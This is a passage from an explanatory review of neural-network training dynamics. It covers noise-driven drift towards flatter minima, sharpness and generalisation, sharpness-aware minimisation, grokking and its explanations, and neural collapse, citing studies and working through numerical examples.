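Bounces grow when the sharpness is above the limit and shrink when it is below. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends of the bounce, and the expansion above shows that this average includes the push towards lower sharpness. Together these equations keep the sharpness near 2/η. They also reproduce the overshoot and loss spikes that occur when a run first reaches the limit, both of which the central flow smooths out. At its coarsest setting, simulating the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent.

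In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) explain how models of this kind fit together. The weights bounce from one side of a centre to the other at every step, the size of the bounces changes more slowly, and the centre drifts more slowly still. The central flow averages over both the bouncing and the changes in size, while their rod flow averages over the bouncing alone. They also derive both flows for Adam and AdamW. For these optimisers, the sharpness settles at a limit when it is measured after rescaling each weight by the optimiser's step size for it.

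Once training reaches zero loss, ∇L is zero, so σ² is zero too and the central flow stops. The edge of stability therefore limits how sharp the solution can be, but it doesn't keep moving the weights towards flatter solutions afterwards. Lowering the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 late in training raises this limit from 200 to 2,000, so a network at the edge can then become sharper again.

### How noise becomes a steady drift

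A continuing drift along the set of minimisers needs another source of bouncing, and noise can provide it. In the setting that Li and colleagues analyse, each step uses one random training example and adds a fresh error of +δ or −δ to its answer. Since these errors average to zero, one might expect the weights to wander at random. A valley with a straight floor shows why they don't. Let s be the position along the floor and y the distance from it, with loss

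L = ½h(s)y².

Every point with y = 0 is a minimiser. At each of these points, the curvature across the valley is h(s), which is also the trace of the Hessian.

The motion across the valley is fast. Each step pulls y a fraction ηh of the way back to the floor and adds a random kick. With label noise, the kick has variance η²δ²h, so kicks are stronger where the valley is steeper. The pull reduces the variance of y by a fraction of about 2ηh per step. After around 1/(ηh) steps, the two effects balance and the variance settles at ηδ²/2, whatever the value of h.

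The slope along the valley is ½h′(s)y². It is zero on the floor, but the weights are rarely exactly there. Because the slope depends on y², kicks to the left and right have the same effect instead of cancelling. The average of y² is ηδ²/2, so the average slope is ¼ηδ²h′(s).

A gradient step multiplies that slope by η, so on average s changes by

−¼η²δ²h′(s)

per step. The weights therefore move towards the part of the valley where h is smaller. Nothing pulls them back, because the loss is the same all along the floor, so these tiny movements add up. The mechanism is the same as at the edge of stability, except that noise causes the bouncing and an overly large step size isn't needed.

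Li and colleagues prove this for general losses. As the step size goes to zero, the weights after T/η² steps follow

dw/dT = −¼δ² ∇_Γ tr H,

where H is the Hessian and ∇_Γ is the gradient along the set of minimisers. This is a steady descent on the Hessian trace. The theorem's smoothness conditions resemble those of the weight-decay theorem, and it covers SGD but not momentum or Adam.

The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, which is 10,000 at η = 0.01 and a million at η = 0.001. The balance across a valley of curvature 1 takes only about 100 steps at η = 0.01 and 1,000 at η = 0.001. Weight decay acts over 1/(ηλ) steps, so reducing the learning rate tenfold makes decay ten times slower but noise-driven drift a hundred times slower. The earlier analysis by Blanc and colleagues was valid for only η^(−1.6) steps, about 1,600 at η = 0.01, which is too few for the weights to move far when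 η is small.

The speed of the drift depends as much on the strength of the noise as on the step size. In the two-weight network, starting from u = 4 and v = 0.25, label errors of ±1 with η = 0.01 would lower the sharpness from 16 to about 6 in 10,000 steps, whereas errors of ±0.1 would need about a million. In *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the same dependence for a class of two-layer networks, where label-noise SGD reaches the lowest possible Hessian trace in about 1/(η²σ²) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, with σ² the noise variance. Their theorem applies when there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples and the units have a suitable smooth response, such as z³ + z. For most networks, nobody has shown that the drift reaches the flattest solution rather than stopping earlier.

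*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) allows finite step sizes, as long as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian stays clearly below 2/η, where η is the step size. It shows that label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The penalty grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. For small steps it is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, but at larger steps it weights the largest eigenvalues more heavily. For example, an eigenvalue halfway to the 2/η limit adds about 39% more than it would to a penalty on the trace alone.

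### Why ordinary batch noise can disappear

Most training doesn't add errors to the labels, and the noise from random batches disappears once the network fits every example exactly. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary minibatch SGD started at a zero-loss solution therefore stays there, however badly that solution generalises.

Batch noise fades gradually as a network approaches a perfect fit. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the variance of the noise is at most proportional to the loss, in line with earlier measurements. Under this assumption, the noise can influence which solution a run approaches, but the drift slows as the loss falls. The drift continues only if something keeps the network from fitting the examples exactly, such as contradictory labels or text with several plausible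 continuations. In those cases the loss levels off above zero, and a theorem about label noise added to a perfect fit doesn't automatically apply.

### Noise that leads to sharper solutions

The drift lowers the Hessian trace because label noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most. The framework of Li and colleagues also covers other kinds of noise, with different effects. For example, noise of equal strength in every direction of weight space makes the weights wander randomly along the set of minimisers. It also causes a drift that lowers the product of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues rather than their sum, the trace.

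In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) calculated the final sharpness exactly for a deep linear network, a chain of matrices with nothing nonlinear in between, that learns a linear rule from noisy answers. They build on earlier results that SGD approximately minimises the training loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of a batch's gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD then favours the one whose gradients fluctuate least. This is also the solution with the lowest Hessian trace if the noise is equally strong in every output. Uneven noise makes the final solution sharper than necessary, and there is no upper limit on how much sharper it can be.

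The effect can be large. Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs, each of variance 1, to two outputs. If both outputs have noise of variance 1, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a final Hessian trace of 8, the lowest possible. If one output's noise variance falls to 0.01, the trace rises to 18.7, and at 0.0001 it is about 146. The second-layer weights for the less noisy output can become large because little noise passes through them, but they still count fully towards the trace.

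This is consistent with the theorem on label noise, because both results predict drift towards a lower trace when there is only one output or when all outputs have equal noise. Xu and colleagues also trained nonlinear networks, including a transformer, on regression and classification, and uneven label noise again gave higher traces than even noise. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that batch noise caused it. It is still uncertain how uneven the noise is in ordinary datasets. The exact formula also describes only the minimum of the modified loss, not SGD's path to it.

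An older counterexample is weaker evidence about drift. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, constructed a loss with two weights and four minima. Two minima are flatter, with a Hessian trace of 8 − 2a, and two are sharper, with a trace of 8 + 10a, where a is a positive constant (6 and 18 when a = 1). SGD's gradient noise disappears at the sharper minima but not at the flatter ones. If the noise is strong enough and SGD settles at all, it settles at a sharper minimum.

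The construction proves that SGD has no universal tendency towards flatness. But its sharper minima also have a lower loss than the flatter ones (−1 compared with −0.25 for a = 1), and no path of constant loss connects them. The construction therefore provides little evidence about movement along a connected set of equally good solutions. Ziyin and colleagues describe their examples as minimal and far from practice.

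Measurements on real images don't settle the question either. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) tracked sharpness while training small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used the Hessian trace and a measure that divides each weight's curvature by its Fisher information, which is roughly how strongly the weight affects the predicted probabilities.

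| Training run | Epoch | Fisher-based sharpness | Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, batches of 32 | 5 | 15,232 | 30.8 | 97.9% |
| MNIST, batches of 32 | 10 | 4,307 | 8.6 | 98.4% |
| MNIST, batches of 32 | 20 | 190 | 0.4 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, batches of 128 | 5 | 308,825 | 680 | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, batches of 128 | 30 | 386,314 | 822 | 80.7% |

Sharpness fell by a factor of 80 in one run and rose by a quarter in the other. But the runs differ in dataset, network and batch size, and each used a single random seed. The CIFAR-10 network was also still learning, so the rise in its sharpness may have been ordinary progressive sharpening.

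The fall on MNIST could also have come from the network becoming more confident, which reduces curvature under cross-entropy. In the one-weight classifier with loss e^(−w), the second derivative is also e^(−w), so sharpness falls exactly as fast as the loss even though there is no set of minimisers to move along. Separating the two effects would require comparing solutions at the same training loss. With batches of 512, the fall on MNIST was much smaller, from 87,570 to 63,909. This is consistent with weaker noise causing less flattening, but the run also made only a sixteenth as many updates per epoch.

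### Does a flatter solution generalise better?

Many researchers care about flatness because they expect flat solutions to predict new data better. The best-known objection comes from *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017). In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the first-layer weights by 10 and dividing all the second-layer weights by 10 leaves the output the same for every input. The network generalises exactly as well as before, but its sharpness can change enormously.

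In the formula that Xu and colleagues give for a two-layer linear network, the Hessian trace is the sum of one term that grows with the square of the first layer and another that grows with the square of the second. If both terms start at 1, the rescaling turns them into 100 and 0.01, so the trace rises from 2 to about 100. Larger factors can increase it without limit. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalises.

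This argument proves that sharp solutions with good generalisation exist, but Ziyin and colleagues note that training may rarely find them. Among the solutions that gradient-based training reaches, the flatter ones could still generalise better on average. This is a reasonable defence of sharpness as a statistical predictor, but the link between sharpness and generalisation has to be checked for each kind of network and optimiser, because it no longer follows from the geometry of the loss.

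Another reply is to change the measure. Rescaling a layer changes both its curvature and its Fisher information, and Ahmed and colleagues prove that the two changes cancel in their measure if it uses the full Fisher matrix. The full matrix was impractical to compute in their experiments, so they used an approximation that treats each weight separately and isn't exactly invariant to rescaling. The approximate measure also added little information beyond the ordinary trace. In the MNIST run above, the ratio between the two stayed close to 500 throughout.

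Ahmed and colleagues' results also show that neither measure reliably predicts accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a learning rate of 0.1 gave the lowest Fisher-based sharpness, 95,287, but a test accuracy of only 60.9%. A learning rate of 0.01 gave a sharpness of 386,314 and an accuracy of 80.7%. They attribute this to unstable training at the high learning rate, and conclude that sharpness is informative only once a run has converged.

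In some models, flattening provably helps. Li and colleagues study a linear rule with d inputs, of which only κ matter. They write each coefficient as u² − v², with separate weights u and v for each input. If the inputs are +1 or −1, the Hessian trace at a perfect fit is four times the sum of all the u² and v². Lowering the trace while keeping the fit perfect therefore leads to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Minimising that sum is a standard way to find the few inputs that matter.

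Label-noise SGD then needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number proportional to d. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the expected squared error of gradient descent on new data is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. Here the drift changes the function the network computes, not just the weights as in the rescaling example. A fall in sharpness alone doesn't show whether the function has changed.

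### Flattening a network in its last few epochs

Engineers can also lower sharpness deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first takes a short trial step in the direction that raises the batch's loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. In the standard version, the trial step has a fixed length ρ, so unlike batch noise it doesn't shrink as the loss approaches zero.

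Zhou and colleagues tested when in training SAM matters. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, switching from SGD to SAM at various points while keeping the total number of epochs and the order of the batches the same. In one experiment, a network trained with SGD for 175 epochs and SAM for the last 25 reached nearly the same test error as one trained with SAM for all 200. Even one to five final epochs of SAM were enough for that network. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also dropped sharply, to about the level reached by training with SAM throughout.

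The reverse order worked much less well. Networks trained with SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest had clearly higher sharpness and test error than networks trained with SAM throughout. In these experiments, the sharpness of the final network depended mostly on which optimiser was used last.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the speed to stability. With the same step size and batch size, a minimum must be flatter to be stable under SAM than under SGD. In their simplified version of SAM, if ρ equals the step size, the upper limit on the sum of the squared eigenvalues is about 62% of the limit for SGD. SGD tends to settle close to its limit, so its solution is unstable under SAM, and the weights leave it exponentially fast. They then settle at a flatter point in the same valley. Zhou and colleagues found that, on the straight line between the two solutions, the loss did not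 rise and the curvature increased gradually towards the SGD solution.

These experiments show how much a short final stage can change a network that SGD has already trained, but because SAM changed sharpness and test error together, they don't show that flatness itself caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that a short final stage had a large effect in adversarial training too, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail. When they introduced it at epoch 180 of 200, error on altered images soon fell to the level of a network trained that way from the start, while error on normal images rose only slightly.

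## Why can a network start to generalise long after it has fitted its training data?

After a network's training loss flattens, slow changes inside it can take it from failing on new examples to getting nearly all of them right. Generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues first described it in *Grokking* (2022). According to Quanta Magazine (2024), they found it by accident when they trained a small network for much longer than usual.

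Researchers trained networks to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables. In the best-known run, a small transformer trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Test loss rose between step 100 and about step 100,000, so an engineer watching it would have had good reason to stop training.

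The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the training set was close to the minimum the network needed to generalise. When they trained on 25 to 30% of the entries in a table of ways to rearrange five objects, each 1% of data they removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

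### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one grokking network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 50 + 80 gives 17 (130 minus 113). They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

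They trained with AdamW on the full training set for 40,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Each epoch was a single step, so the weight-decay clock of 1/(ηλ) steps was 1,000 epochs and the run lasted 40 clock periods, compared with about two for the language model of Donaghy and colleagues. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low and then rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

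The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with the school formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This wave equals 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

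The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their waves. If all five waves count equally, some of the scores for 50 + 80 are as follows.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

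The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which tie. With only one wave, some wrong answer would always score 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. Using several frequencies gives the correct answer a clear lead without requiring very large weights. The real network gives the waves somewhat different strengths, but the principle is the same.

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms for these five frequencies in the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines into the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

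### What happens while both losses are flat

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the terms for the five key frequencies (and a constant). It is low if the general circuit works well by itself.
- Excluded loss is the training loss when the output loses those frequencies and keeps everything else. It is low if the network can get the training examples right from memory.

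These measures divide the run into three phases, after which the network is stable.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat, low | flat, high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | flat, low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

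For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves barely changed, but the excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was relying less and less on memorised training examples. The sum of the squared weights also fell slowly, which suggests that weight decay drove the change.

Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, after the general circuit had formed. The general circuit gives the right answer for a new pair, but the memorising part of the network adds its own scores, which are meaningless for pairs outside the training set. The network outputs the right answer only once the general circuit outweighs this interference. During cleanup, the weights shrank faster and the memorised solution faded.

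Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, show the same thing in a simpler task. Their network received strings of thirty 0s and 1s and had to determine whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. While it was memorising its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights on all thirty digits. Weight decay then gradually shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits. Most weights moved smoothly from the old solution to the new one, but test performance improved abruptly when the last weights on irrelevant digits disappeared.

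The restricted and excluded losses are progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in test performance. But computing them requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that the internal representation keeps simplifying for tens of thousands of steps after the jump, and cites work in which test accuracy later collapses.

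### Why the general circuit takes over

The memorised solution already fits the training data, so something else has to favour the general one. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the circuit behind the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger output scores for the same weight norm. Cross-entropy rewards larger scores and weight decay penalises larger weights, so training shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

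A model with two weights illustrates the idea. Let g be the strength of a general circuit and m the strength of a memorising one, and let a training example's score be 2g + m, so that the general circuit is twice as efficient. On a new example, the general circuit adds 2g to the right answer, while the memorising circuit adds m to a wrong one. Suppose training has reached g = 0 and m = 10, and the training loss holds 2g + m at 10. The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues implies that weak weight decay of strength λ then moves the weights along the line 2g + m = 10 towards the point with the smallest norm.

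| Time t | g | m | g² + m² | Training score | New example: right answer | New example: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5/λ | 1.57 | 6.85 | 49.4 | 10 | 3.15 | 6.85 |
| 1/λ | 2.53 | 4.94 | 30.8 | 10 | 5.06 | 4.94 |
| 2/λ | 3.46 | 3.08 | 21.5 | 10 | 6.92 | 3.08 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The training score never changes. On the new example, the right answer's score steadily catches up with the wrong answer's and passes it just before t = 1/λ. Accuracy on such examples then goes from 0 to 100%. Some memorisation remains at the end, because a mixture of the two circuits has a smaller norm than the general circuit alone.

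This model starts with the memorising circuit already in place. To explain why that circuit comes first, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the general circuit is slower to learn. In their simulation, delayed generalisation required the general circuit to be both slower to learn and more efficient. When the two circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell.

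### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

A memorising circuit needs extra weight for every example it stores, whereas a general circuit already gets new examples right. The theory therefore predicts that memorising takes less weight than generalising for very small datasets and more for large ones, with a critical size at which the two are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues first measured the norm required for memorisation and for the trigonometric algorithm separately, using addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed a larger norm to reach a given score as the dataset grew. Networks trained on large datasets relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm, and the norm they needed didn't depend on the amount of data. Results varied considerably between random seeds, but the trends matched the predictions.

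The theory also predicts that a network can lose its general solution if its training set shrinks below the critical size. To test this, the researchers trained networks on the full table and then continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This differs from the usual kind of forgetting, in which new material displaces old, because the smaller dataset contained only examples the network already got right.

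The threshold for ungrokking was almost the same at every strength of weight decay tested. This is the most persuasive of the tests, because one might expect stronger decay to preserve the general solution. In the theory, the strength of decay affects how fast the network switches, while the relative efficiency of the two circuits determines which one it ends up using. Ungrokking also occurred in other tasks.

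Close to the critical size, the two circuits might coexist and produce middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended in this state, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. This is weaker support for the theory, which allows semi-grokking but doesn't require it. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have generalised fully with more training.

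Which solution is more efficient also depends on how the network is built. Pearce and colleagues' modular-addition network generalised only if at least one of its weight matrices was a product of two smaller ones. When they trained the combined matrices directly, the network didn't generalise, even with weight decay. The combined matrices of the general solution have a large norm, so weight decay no longer favours that solution.

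### The weight norm and the lazy phase

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2023), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in terms of the weight norm rather than circuits. They trained networks with the norm held fixed at various values. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, but the test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a large norm can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise badly until weight decay brings the norm down.

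If decay shrinks the norm from w₀ as w₀e^(−γt), it reaches the favourable value w_c after a time

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the decay rate γ doubles the delay, while doubling the initial norm adds only 0.69/γ to it. In a small network that learned to imitate another network, the time to generalise was indeed inversely proportional to the decay strength.

This account also suggests how to produce grokking on purpose. Liu and colleagues enlarged the initial weights of a network and trained it on only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST digits. The network fitted them quickly but generalised much later. The effect was weaker with film reviews. With initial weights six times the usual size, the network fitted its 1,000 training reviews within 100 steps but started to generalise only after about 1,000 steps.

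In modular arithmetic, a network without a useful representation of the numbers has to memorise every pair as a separate fact, which makes its weight norm grow. Once it has a good representation, it can do the task with a much smaller norm.

Kumar and colleagues propose another explanation, that grokking is a switch from lazy to rich learning. In the lazy phase, a network fits its data by recombining the features it started with, which barely change. In the rich phase, it develops new features suited to the task. This explanation overlaps with the weight-norm one, because large initial weights tend to make learning lazy. When weights are large, a small relative change in them is enough to fit the data. But a network can develop new features without its weight norm falling, so the lazy-to-rich explanation covers cases that the weight-norm explanation doesn't.

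### Two tests of the norm's role

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the logarithmic formula into a theorem about the number of steps between fitting the training data and generalising:

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_fit / V_final).

V_fit is the squared norm when the network has fitted its training data, V_final is the squared norm after grokking, and γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step. The theorem treats the network as approximately linear near a perfect fit and gives the delay only up to a constant factor. The theorem was tested in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition.

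The results support the direction of the formula's predictions more than its exact form. Across 49 runs with seven moduli, measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. But from modulus 53 to modulus 127, the average predicted delay fell from 1,679 steps to 1,004, while the measured delay fell from 2,086 to 585. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 20 should have made grokking roughly 20 times slower, but it became about 120 times slower, taking 100,350 steps instead of 840.

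Two of their interpretations are also doubtful. They report that no network grokked with weight decay of 0.01 or less, but those runs lasted only 15,000 steps, and the weight-decay timescale at 0.01 is 100,000 steps. They also say that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per step, faster than weight decay of 0.1% would produce, and they attribute this to AdamW. But shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by 0.2%, so the observed decline was slower than decay alone would cause.

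A correlation between norm and delay could arise because both depend on something else, so Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. In ordinary runs on addition modulo 59, their small network without normalisation layers always grokked at a norm of about 55, whether it trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs, as if that norm were a threshold. They then repeated the training, but from a point after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

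| Norm, relative to its usual value at grokking | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm in the table, so it does not have to cross a threshold, but a larger norm delays grokking. The delay grows approximately as e^(7.5ρ), where ρ is the relative norm in the first column, so raising ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles it. Four moduli between 41 and 71 gave nearly the same exponent. The growth slows at the top of the range, where raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.30 should multiply the delay by 9.5 according to this formula, but the actual factor was 6.8.

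This is good evidence that a high norm delays grokking in this network. Holding the norm at its usual value produced almost no delay, so rescaling at every step wasn't the cause. Smaller steps relative to the weights don't fully explain the delay either, since an eightfold higher learning rate shortened the wait only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm drifted back. The evidence that a norm below the usual value speeds up grokking is weaker, because Truong and colleagues couldn't distinguish the speed-up from the effect of stronger weight decay.

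The experiment also shows that stopping training too early can mislead. At a relative norm of 1.30, no run had generalised by step 20,000, and the group had earlier concluded from such runs that a high norm prevents grokking. But most of them generalised by step 30,000.

The logarithmic and exponential laws are compatible because one applies when the norm can fall and the other when it can't. But both come from the same small group in Vietnam, and the exponential law has no theoretical derivation. Other researchers would need to reproduce the exponents before anyone relied on them.

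### Grokking without a falling norm

A falling weight norm can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their original million-step run. Liu and colleagues also used none when they trained a network on molecular properties, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. Truong and colleagues list further cases from other groups. Golechha found grokking on image and text data while the norm was increasing, and Notsawo and colleagues produced it by favouring sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones.

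Nanda and colleagues, however, found that their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, meaning a rule such as weight decay that favours simpler solutions. Rounding errors may explain the discrepancy, since Prieto and colleagues found that these errors can stop a network without weight decay from generalising on the same task. So in some runs, weight decay may be necessary mainly because it keeps the scores small enough to avoid these errors.

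Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. The drift towards larger margins that Soudry and colleagues and Lyu and Li studied makes this plausible, because a larger margin for a given norm is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. That drift is slow, which would also explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. But nobody has shown that this happens in the modular-arithmetic networks.

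Normalisation layers can make the delay depend less on the weight norm. Truong and colleagues repeated their experiment on a one-layer attention model. Without normalisation, the delay was even more sensitive to the norm, with an exponent of about 15, so 10% more norm made grokking nearly five times slower. After they added LayerNorm, a common normalisation layer, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most a factor of two. We would expect this if the norm matters only where it determines the size of the outputs. Language models contain many normalisation layers, so the exponential law shouldn't be applied to their total weight norm.

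### Is grokking a product of unusual experiments?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking has little direct relevance to practical training. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Researchers who produced it on images or text typically did so by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings have failed.

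Experiments on grokking largely support this description. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on their digit task and found that the delay occurred only when network size, amount of data and weight decay were all in the right range. Training and test loss fell together when weight decay was somewhat higher, while the network kept its memorised solution when weight decay was too low.

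*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found limits on model size and dataset size too. Song and Ye trained small transformers on modular division and separately measured how long each size of model took to memorise an equally large set of random answers. Small models generalised without delay, including many that had enough capacity to memorise the data. Larger models memorise faster, and consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

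Memorising also takes longer when there is more data. From their measurements, Song and Ye predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no model of any size would grok consistently. At moduli 197 and 199, no model size they tested showed a delay in all ten runs. These models had normalisation layers, so memorising and generalising can compete even when the total norm doesn't control the outputs.

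Another criticism, which Jeffares and van der Schaar credit to Kumar and colleagues, is that grokking often looks dramatic because researchers plot accuracy, while the loss curves are less remarkable. The choice of metric does explain the suddenness. In the two-weight model above, the scores change gradually and only accuracy jumps. But it doesn't explain the delay, which also appears in the loss. In Power and colleagues' run, the test loss got worse for about 100,000 steps before it improved, and in Nanda and colleagues' run it stayed high for thousands of epochs after the training loss had flattened.

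Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves see grokking as a useful test case for broader theories. Studying it led researchers to look for progress measures and exposed the rounding problem in the softmax. They also point to effects that don't depend on a dramatic jump in accuracy. In some studies, a network's robustness to altered inputs, or its performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, kept improving after ordinary test performance had levelled off.

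The sharp transition probably depends on the task having only two kinds of solution. Varma and colleagues point out that modular addition has a fast, inefficient way to memorise and a slow, efficient way to generalise, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and other skills, and these differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the largest models may be grokking many things at different speeds. If so, average performance across tasks could improve smoothly even if individual abilities appeared late and abruptly.

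## Do the internal representations keep getting simpler?

Representations in image classifiers often keep getting simpler, at least in the last layer and on the training images. Long after the network has fitted its training data, its representations of images from the same class keep getting more alike. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the representation keeps simplifying for thousands of steps after test accuracy jumps. But the simplification is weaker on new data, it doesn't always help generalisation, and some measures of complexity rise at the same time.

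### Neural collapse

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its activations, from which the output layer computes one score per class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to these activations after the training error reaches zero, while the training loss is still falling towards zero. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

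- **NC1:** The activations of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- **NC2:** The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, which is as wide as possible.
- **NC3:** The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- **NC4:** The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the image's activations.

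With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle around their average. They point 120 degrees apart, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/2. The general formula holds because vectors measured from their own average add up to zero. If C vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c, which is zero only when c = −1/(C − 1). For ten classes that gives −1/9, or about 96 degrees.

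Suppose the three means are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the output weights equal the means, as in NC3. An image with activations (0.2, 0.5) then gets scores of 0.20, 0.33 and −0.53, so the network chooses the second class. The distances to the three means are 0.94, 0.79 and 1.53, so the second mean is also the nearest. The highest score always goes to the class with the nearest mean here because the means all have the same length. Papyan and colleagues proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the output layer is the maximum-margin classifier. Gradient descent moves towards that classifier under the conditions of Soudry and colleagues' theorem.

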